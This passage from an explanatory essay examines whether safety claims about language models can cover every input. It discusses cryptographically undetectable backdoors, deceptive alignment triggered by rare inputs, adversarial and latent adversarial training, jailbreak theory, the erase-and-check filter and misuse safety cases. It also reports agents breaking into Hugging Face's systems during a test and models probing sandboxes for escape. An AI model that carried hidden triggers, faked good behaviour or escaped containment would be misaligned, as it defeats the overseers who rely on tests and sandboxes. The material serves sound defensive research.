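which is greatest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). If such a model gets through training, it misbehaves at some point in use with probability m/(n + m). That is about 1% if use lasts a hundredth as long as training, and 99% if it lasts a hundred times as long. The calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish training from use. A model that can has no need to gamble.

### Triggers planted with cryptography

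Someone who plants a trigger can make it as hard to find as the factors of a huge number. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm leaves a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer. It can then secretly sell applicants advice on which small details to alter to get their loans approved.

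They proved three results about what the bank cannot do in a feasible time:

| What the bank can examine | Models covered | What the bank cannot do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | any classifier | find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data | models trained with random Fourier features | tell a backdoored model from a clean one | certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
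| Weights and training data | random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | tell a backdoored model from a clean one | finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard |

The first result uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The altered classifier treats some of the less noticeable digits in an application as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. A bank that could read the weights might discover the check, but it still couldn't forge a valid signature, even after seeing some applications that contain one.

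In the other two results, the bank can't tell that a backdoor exists even though it has all the weights. The training methods begin by drawing random numbers. The firm secretly draws these from a distribution with a hidden pattern but otherwise follows the training method honestly. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

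These results could limit verification too. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial inputs, and someone can plant undetectable backdoors in those classifiers. Each robust classifier then has a backdoored counterpart with an adversarial input near every ordinary input, and no fast test can tell the two apart. A sound verifier must not certify the backdoored classifier. If the verifier is also fast, it must almost always fail to certify the robust one as well, because otherwise its output could be used to tell them apart.

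Nobody has shown that this happens with common training methods. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 results for visible weights apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Large pre-trained networks don't meet this condition. Later researchers used indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it does, to extend the results to language models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this remains far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor in that construction must contain scrambled circuits. A completed proof for a perturbation ball also rules out any trigger inside the ball, whoever trained the network.

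The bank has some defences that don't depend on detecting a backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm followed the training method, although producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It could train the classifier a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive this. It could also add random noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing. This works only if the bank knows how large a change the backdoor needs, and a firm that knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

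An attacker who can only poison the data, by labelling training examples to teach the trigger, has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if the labelled examples are enough to teach a model the trigger, a defender with equally many examples can repeat the training and recover it. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which developers don't have when they suspect a model of hiding a trigger of its own.

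### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Developers may not need to find the trigger in advance. They could check, as each input arrives, whether the model is responding to it abnormally. If the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has published, this check would apply when an input first contained them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. An attacker chooses a function f and a distribution D of inputs. Chance picks a trigger x* from D. The attacker then chooses a second function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs:

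Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x), with x drawn from D] ≤ ε, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which it received. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess, because nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is comparable to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models, each on fresh samples of the suspect model's behaviour, and lets them vote on the input. If the majority disagrees with the suspect model, the defender treats the input as a trigger.

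If d = 1,000, ε is one in a billion and each new model gets a million samples, the chance that a model's samples include an input on which f and f* differ is at most 0.1%. When they include no such input, a suitable learning method mispredicts a random new input at most another 0.1% of the time. Voting reduces the combined error further.

This defence may require too much computation. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no defender with a feasible running time can do noticeably better than guessing for arbitrary circuits, which can compute about the same functions as neural networks. But some simple classes of function, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if all inputs are equally likely, defending it takes no more time than running it once.

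The Alignment Research Center's essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* examines how much of this applies to a model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. Ordinary training, rather than an attacker, would produce such a model. The essay gives reasons to doubt that the voting defence would work. The trigger would depend on the model's reasoning, not on chance, and retraining could produce models with the same hidden plan, which would then vote for the harmful answer.

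The computational theorem may also be too pessimistic. A defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and developers can record the whole process that produced their model. ARC therefore suggests using information about training but doesn't offer a method.

### Studying the model on ordinary inputs

Christiano argues for a narrower analysis. He reasons that a part of the network that never does anything on the training data cannot become intelligent, because gradient descent improves the network's behaviour on those data. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that also runs during training but leads to good behaviour there. If so, developers might be able to find the danger by studying the model's internal calculations on ordinary inputs, without ever producing the trigger.

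He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. The humans solve every problem they receive, so tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The model in the RSA-2048 example would likewise have to check ordinary text for the factors, even though it never finds them there.

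The argument applies to models trained by gradient descent, not to backdoors that somebody wrote into the weights, so it is compatible with the results of Goldwasser and colleagues. Christiano also says that the argument won't work as well for benign failures, which require no intelligent machinery.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that any of this could provide a guarantee. Someone using adversarial training would need to find every way the model could fail, and it would be hard to know when she had succeeded. He thought tools for studying a model's internals could make it safer, but nobody could guarantee that they reveal every possible failure in a form people understand.

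Shah also objected that the argument about training data seemed to assume the model would not be intelligent outside that data. Christiano replied that he made no such assumption. He said a model may act intelligently in new situations, but the parts responsible must have done something useful in training, since training made them intelligent. Shah accepted this and said he had misread a sentence in the original argument.

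They also disagreed about how much computation verification would take. Christiano had suggested using a slow, trusted model to define acceptable behaviour and proving that a faster model always meets that definition. Shah expected such a proof to require running the trusted model many more times than training would, especially in a complex environment. Christiano replied that the proof might take fairly little computation if acceptable behaviour is easy to achieve and the task uses most of the network's capacity. Shah agreed that his objection did not hold in every case.

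Christiano's reply identifies where to look, but an inspector might not recognise what she finds. A model with good aims and one with bad aims might use the same machinery for planning and differ only in a small condition that never holds in training. The check for that condition could also be so convoluted that nobody can tell what it does. Christiano warns against repeatedly training away the failures inspectors find, because this could leave only the ones they can't understand. If the tools reveal a potentially catastrophic failure, he would treat it as a near miss and rethink the project.

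### Relaxed adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training needs an input on which the model fails, while relaxed adversarial training can use a description of such an input. Hubinger, following Christiano, calls this description a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "a text containing the factors of RSA-2048", even though nobody can write the text it describes.

An adversary, usually another AI system, proposes a description α. An overseer then estimates how likely a situation fitting α is to arise in use, and how likely the model would be to act unacceptably in it. The overseer might be a person assisted by copies of the model. The adversary looks for the description that makes the product of the two estimates as large as possible, and this product becomes the penalty:

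penalty = max over α of [Pr(α arises) × Pr(the model acts unacceptably, given α)].

Finally, training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, and the adversary searches again.

Suppose the overseer estimates a 1% chance that the factors will appear while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.9%. If training removes the check for the factors and the overseer can see this, the second estimate might fall to one in 10,000, which would lower the penalty to one in a million.

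If the estimates are right, the penalty can't exceed the model's total chance of acting unacceptably, because each description covers only the failures that fit it. The penalty can be much lower if the model has many unrelated triggers.

Christiano originally wanted to restrict which descriptions the adversary could use. He would have allowed "an input that contains X" but not "a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because a model can't be expected to behave well in a situation defined by its bad behavior. Hubinger instead takes into account the probability that the situation arises. The adversary may then propose even "an input on which the model acts unacceptably", but the overseer has to do all the work of estimating how likely such an input is.

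The overseer can't run the model on a text that nobody can write, so she has to predict its behaviour from its internals. Hubinger concludes that the method depends almost entirely on transparency, the ability to understand what a model is doing inside. An overseer who starts out sceptical can penalise any model she doesn't understand, which protects her from being fooled by an opaque one. But training then has to produce a model that is capable, safe and clear enough to convince her, and Hubinger considers this the hardest condition to meet.

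Relying on copies of the model she is judging is also risky for the overseer, since they may share its bad intentions. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that developers already trust. If the overseer later discovers a problem, developers could search through saved versions to find when it appeared and retrain from just before that point.

A model can also be safe only because it hasn't yet concluded that deception would serve its aims. More time or new information could lead it to that conclusion. The overseer therefore has to predict how the model could change during use, as well as what it would do now.

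### Attacking internal states

The adversary can also change a model's activations directly. Researchers call this latent adversarial training. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer when the model reads x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the normal output is g(h(x)). The adversary adds a change δ of limited size to the activations in order to make the output as bad as possible. Training then adjusts the weights so that the output stays acceptable:

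minimise the average over x of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss on g(h(x) + δ)].

The adversary wouldn't need the factors to trigger the RSA-2048 model's bad behaviour. If one number inside the network indicates whether the input contains them, the adversary can change it from the value for "no" to the value for "yes" and see the behaviour immediately. Training could then remove the behaviour.

A harmless model might fail this kind of test. For instance, a model that predicts what a hostile AI system would do needs some internal representation of hostile plans, and the adversary might redirect those plans into the model's own actions. Penalising the model for this could remove a useful ability. A harmful model might pass because it stores the condition for misbehaving in such a scrambled form that only a very large change would trigger the misbehaviour. Christiano saw that the limit on the adversary's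 changes is hard to choose. The adversary has to be able to produce every failure that could really happen, but with too much freedom it can make any model fail.

An adversary that can set the activations freely tests a stricter claim than one about all inputs. In the small network from the explanation of verifiers, y is the sum of two neurons that can each reach 2, but no permitted input brings both to 2 at once. The claim that y is at most 3 holds for every permitted input, but it fails if the adversary can set each neuron to any value between 0 and 2, because setting both to 2 gives y = 4.

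An internal state that makes the model fail may therefore be a false alarm. Verifiers already accept this risk when they use interval bounds. Christiano suggested that accepting it could also help with large models, because giving the adversary more options makes its search easier and can also shorten a proof of safety.

Latent adversarial training, as researchers practise it, doesn't support such a strong claim. It searches only near the states that training inputs produce, and a real trigger may put the network in a very different state. The search can also miss failures in the region it searches.

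Latent adversarial training has still worked better than ordinary adversarial training in some experiments. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it to remove planted triggers from image and text models. Compared with adversarial training on inputs, it usually improved both robustness to new kinds of attack and performance on ordinary data. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) had the adversary aim for a specific harmful behaviour and removed planted triggers from language models without knowing what the triggers were. This is encouraging evidence that developers can remove a trigger they can't write down, although the researchers could confirm the removal only because somebody knew the triggers.

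### Listing a model's features

A developer might be able to replace the claim about every input with one about everything the model can represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes identifying all of a model's features, the properties it represents internally, such as a text being in French. With a complete list, developers might be able to show that no feature or combination of features could carry out deliberate deception.

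A list of a model's features would be far shorter than a list of its possible states. A thousand on-or-off features can form about 10³⁰¹ combinations, but an inspector would start with only a thousand entries. She would still have to understand how the features work together, because a plan to deceive could consist of parts that each look harmless.

The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent five features as five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Reading one feature then picks up about 31% of a neighbouring one, which causes little trouble if the two are rarely active together. But individual neurons don't stand for individual features, so an inspector can't make the list by looking at the neurons one by one.

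Researchers have tried to recover the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The list was still far from complete. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

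A longer list might not be enough. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests with features from sparse autoencoders. A simpler method, looking for a single direction in the model's activations, worked better on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. As a result, they gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

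Sparse autoencoders also learn their features from a model's activations on a collection of texts. If a feature is active only when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, no text in the collection will activate it, so it will be missing from the list of learned features. The mechanism that checks for the factors may still show up, as Christiano's argument predicts, but an inspector would have to recognise its purpose without seeing an input that passes the check.

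## Which prompts a safety claim about a language model can cover

Developers who can't find every trigger inside a language model can still make a claim about the prompts it will receive. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and it can be any sequence of tokens. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, which is too many for anyone to list. Many current models accept prompts more than a thousand times as long.

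Verifiers of image classifiers usually start with a ball around one photograph, meaning all the images close to it. The closest equivalent for text is the set of prompts that differ from a given prompt in a few tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens has about 10 million neighbours that differ in one token and about 50 trillion that differ in two. But a small change to a prompt can reverse its meaning, so the right response to the original may be wrong for its neighbour. An example is replacing "without" with "while" in "Write to my tenant without threatening her". A user can also reword a request completely and still ask for the same thing, and the set excludes the reworded version because it differs in far more than a few tokens.

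Someone attacking a language model doesn't have to keep changes to the prompt small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that a user trying to get past a model's safeguards has no reason to hide the changes. The added text can be obvious nonsense and longer than the request itself.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt makes a bad behaviour the model's usual response, however rare that behaviour is when the model writes without a prompt. Under those assumptions, training that only makes bad behaviour rarer can't ensure that no prompt brings it out.

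The proof treats the model as a mixture of two writers. One behaves badly, the other behaves well, and the probability that the model gives to a text s is

M(s) = αB(s) + (1 − α)G(s),

where B(s) and G(s) are the probabilities that the bad and the good writer would produce s. The number α is the bad writer's share before the model has read anything. Every sentence also has a score from −1 to +1 for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. Wolf and colleagues make two main assumptions about the bad writer. Its sentences have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever text came before. And each new sentence that it writes is, on average, at least e^β times as likely to come from it as from the good writer (they average the logarithm of this ratio).

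A prompt is then evidence about which writer produced it. If it consists of n sentences typical of the bad writer, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the bad writer by about e^(βn). Suppose α is one in a million and β is 3, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 20. After five sentences the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of the bad writer. After seven they are about 1,300 to 1, and the model continues the text almost exactly as the bad writer would.

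The theorem puts a limit on how long the prompt has to be. To bring the average score of the next sentence below γ + ε, a prompt of

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences is enough. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, that is six sentences. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 2.3 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. If the developer places a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text, the prompt the attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of that instruction. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer samples n answers and shows the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra (ln n)/β sentences, or about 2.3 when n is 1,000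 and β is 3.

### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that the model shows with "finite probability", but a positive probability is not enough. A model that inserts an insult with a chance of one in a million at every sentence, regardless of the preceding text, will eventually insult somebody, yet no prompt can raise the chance. The theorem doesn't apply because the model contains no persistent bad writer whose share a prompt could increase. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that such a writer exists.

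Wolf and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the training data. A language model learns from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and its output imitates whichever source the text so far resembles. This is plausible for tone and opinion, but it is less clear that a chatbot, after much further training on how to respond to users, still infers from their words what kind of writer to imitate.

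They also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open chatbot. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into two writers, so they trained a copy of the chatbot to make disagreeable statements and stand in for the bad writer. They then prompted the original chatbot with text from the copy. Its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the length implied by their fitted values of α and β, although some answers still avoided the bad behaviour. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

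In the experiments, α was between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and β was between 5 and 20. Dividing ln(1/α) by β gives one to six sentences. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which take no special knowledge to express, so the experiments don't show that a few sentences would draw out competent help with something dangerous. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, not a long and accurate set of instructions.

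The formula gives a length at which some prompt succeeds, but a much shorter prompt may succeed too. Limiting prompts to less than that length therefore doesn't guarantee safety, even when the length is large.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may also have a mixed effect, making the bad writer rarer but easier to tell apart from the good one. A measurement of β suggests this, since it was about five times as large in the chatbot as in the model before safety training. If training lowered α from one in a thousand to one in a trillion and raised β from 1 to 5, ln(1/α)/β would fall from 6.9 sentences to 5.5, so a slightly shorter prompt would be enough.

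The theorem doesn't apply if a developer removes the bad writer entirely, so that α is zero. Testing can't confirm this, because no feasible number of samples can distinguish zero from one in 10 trillion. It is more practical to add something outside the model, such as a separate filter that blocks some prompts. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only models whose output depends solely on fixed weights and the preceding text.

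### A guarantee for a filter

Kumar and colleagues built such a filter, called erase-and-check, and proved a result about it. The filter uses an existing classifier that labels a text as harmful or safe. It checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the classifier labels any of these texts as harmful, the filter rejects the prompt.

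Let x be a harmful request that the classifier flags, and let a be any text of at most d tokens. The guarantee covers the set

X = { x + a : a has at most d tokens },

where x + a means x followed by a. If a has k tokens, then erasing the last k tokens of x + a leaves exactly x. That text is among those the procedure checks, and the classifier flags it, so the procedure rejects x + a. With d = 20, the set contains about 10¹⁰⁰ versions of each request, but the procedure needs at most 21 checks per prompt.

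Published defences without such a proof have often failed once attackers adapted to them, which is why Kumar and colleagues wanted a guarantee.

The method also works for additions in other places, but it requires more checks. The counts below are for a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which may be additions.

| Where the added tokens may be | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
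| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues measured running times on safe prompts that averaged about 14 tokens. With a small classifier they trained for the purpose, the procedure took 0.3 seconds to allow for one block of up to 20 tokens and 28 seconds to allow for six scattered tokens.

The guarantee applies only to requests that the classifier flags before anything is added to them, so it holds for the same share of plain harmful requests as the classifier catches. Llama 2, which the team only instructed to judge the prompts, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests from a public collection. The small classifier caught all 120 that the team had kept out of its training. By the rule for clean tests in the discussion of failure probabilities, 120 successes show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 2.5% of such requests. These requests were also short and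 blunt, at most 33 tokens each. If an attacker rewords a request so that the classifier no longer recognises it, the proof doesn't apply, and Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

The error rate on safe prompts matters too, because a classifier that flagged every text would have a perfect guarantee but be useless. The procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the small classifier when it allowed for additions of up to 20 tokens at the end. More checks bring more chances of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged one text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts, and 1,800 would reject about 84%. The errors are not independent, though, and the small classifier still accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when it had to allow for a block of 30 tokens. It was trained on shortened versions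 of safe prompts, so it had learned not to flag them.

The guarantee causes some false alarms because it covers every short addition to a prompt, including additions that make the request innocent. If the classifier flags "how do I make a bomb", the procedure must also reject "how do I make a bomb shelter", because it can't distinguish "shelter" from an attacker's addition.

The guarantee is strong because the rule is one-sided: a single flag is enough. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote instead, and Kumar and colleagues prove that a comparable vote over shortened prompts could never certify additions longer than d/2. They can use the one-sided rule because they protect against only one kind of error. They argue that users have no reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful. However, someone who wanted to disrupt another person's service might make that person's prompts look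 harmful.

A developer can save time by giving up the guarantee and checking only some of the shortened texts. In tests, checking a random 30% of them still caught more than 90% of the adversarial prompts. The original request would be among the checked texts only about 30% of the time, so the classifier presumably also recognised many requests that still had part of the addition attached. The tests used only one attack, and the classifier might recognise fewer of these partly shortened requests with a different one.

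### Limiting effort and harm instead of prompts

A certificate for one filter covers much less than a claim that a chatbot is safe to release. Developers have begun to make the broader claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the definition in a British defence standard, which requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries, where the aim is to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Such a claim can be true even if some prompts produce harmful answers.

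The simplest kind of safety case for a language model covers every prompt. In what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question, so no prompt could make it do so. However, the evidence comes from tests with particular prompts, and a better prompt might reveal an ability that those tests missed. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

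*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument of this second kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer claims that releasing the assistant raises the expected harm from a certain class of misuse by no more than a threshold T. This claim does not require the safeguards to stop every harmful prompt.

To support this, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. A red team then tries to get answers to them. Its members may type anything, in any order, and the developer records how long each member needs. These times give a curve E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

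The developer turns this curve into an estimate of harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the harm from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

If a person makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The extra time reduces harm by making people give up before they succeed. The developer calculates R for the assistant with its safeguards, subtracts the R expected if nobody had the assistant, and compares the difference with T.

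For example, suppose 100 people a year attempt something that takes 300 answers, at 10 requests per day, and that 5% of those who get all the answers succeed. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days, and 20 of the 100 would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is one per year. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days and only two people would persist for 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1. The safeguards have failed for both of these people, but the safety claim may still be true.

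The claim covers any prompt that a novice might write during such an attempt. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work. The calculation excludes experts and well-funded groups. For them, and for every other route to harm, the developer relies on a separate judgement that the assistant isn't capable enough to raise the risk above the threshold.

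A longer search did not make the claim about every input to Redwood Research's injury filter any truer. In a safety case about misuse, however, the extra search time is itself the protection, as long as people can't share what they find. A universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets an answer to any request, would remove the 60 extra days for everyone who learned of it. In the example, the expected number of successes per year would rise from 0.1 back to one.

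Clymer and colleagues expect that somebody may find such a method after release, so the red team keeps searching while the assistant is in use, and it may look for methods online or buy them. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They simulated a case in which a universal jailbreak appears suddenly and nobody can repair the damage. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because people in the middle of an attempt still needed time to finish it, so acting within one month was soon enough. That would be too late for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and they leave such harms as an open question.

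The numbers in the calculation come largely from expert judgement. If six people instead of two would persist for 90 days, the expected number of successes would triple. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is better than no model. They advise developers to choose pessimistic values, but warn that overly pessimistic ones would raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

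Another premise is that the model will behave in use as it does in tests, which raises the problem of triggers again. The example safety case argues that deliberate deception is not a concern here, partly because language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to reassess this for each new model.

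### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A language model can also do harm before any user prompts it. During a test in July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside the company or by the public. They therefore contain no claim about customers' prompts. The relevant inputs are those a model receives during training, such as its tasks, the results of its own actions and material from any service it can reach.

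OpenAI recommends improving training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and containing the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. It also recommends monitoring the model's actions so that an alarm can pause a run before harm occurs, setting limits beyond which a run may not proceed, and tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested. The company describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

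Containment lets developers claim that nothing the model does can affect anything outside the sandbox. This claim is true for every input if the sandbox is secure, even if the model behaves badly, so it avoids the difficulties, described in earlier sections, of claiming that the model behaves well on every training input. But the sandbox is a program that takes the model's actions as inputs. A capable model that searches for a way out is an attacker, so the claim about the sandbox has to cover adversarial inputs. OpenAI recommends testing the sandbox with versions of the models in training, which brings the test closer to the real threat but, like any test, can't show that no escape exists.

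OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which removes many of the inputs that nobody could list in advance. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's aims, and relies more on alignment and controls on the wider system as more people gain access. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

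### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach meant to give much stronger guarantees than a safety case can. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The proof covers every situation that the world model allows, so a prompt matters only through what it leads the system to do.

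Suppose a language model advises the operators of a dam, and a simple controller opens the gate whenever the water reaches a certain mark. In the world model, at most 100 cubic metres of water flow in per second, and within an hour the open gate releases water at least as fast as it arrives. At most 360,000 cubic metres can enter during that hour. If the reservoir has room for 600,000 cubic metres above the mark, it can't overflow, whatever anyone types and whatever the language model recommends. The proof covers all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens without examining any of them. But if a rusty gate takes two hours to open, 720,000 cubic metres can enter and the dam may overflow. The proof would still contain no error, but the world model would have left out the gate's delay.

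Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for the harms that people fear most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could reason from, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof covering biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because researchers do not yet know what all human DNA does. He likes using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He also thinks that developers who built only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, could not compete.

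Supporters of formal proof accept many of these points, but they expect attackers to become so much more powerful over the next decade that ordinary testing will be inadequate. They also expect AI systems to make proofs far easier to produce. If they are right, the small role of formal proof in engineering so far is a poor guide to its future.

That reply is convincing about the effort proofs take but doesn't answer the objection about the world model. A faster theorem prover can derive more from the assumption that the gate opens within an hour, but somebody still has to inspect the gate to check that assumption. Making proofs easier helps most where engineers can describe the relevant part of the world almost exactly, as they can for much software and hardware. Even there, chip designers often prove the smaller parts of a design correct and test the whole with random simulations.

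A guarantee can also cover every prompt when a language model writes software. The model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small, trusted checker releases the program only if the proof is valid. If the checker works correctly, every program it releases meets the specification, no matter what the user asked or how the model behaves. If the model fails to find a proof, the user gets nothing. The specification also has to include everything that matters, because a proof that a program sorts a list correctly doesn't rule out that it also deletes the user's files.
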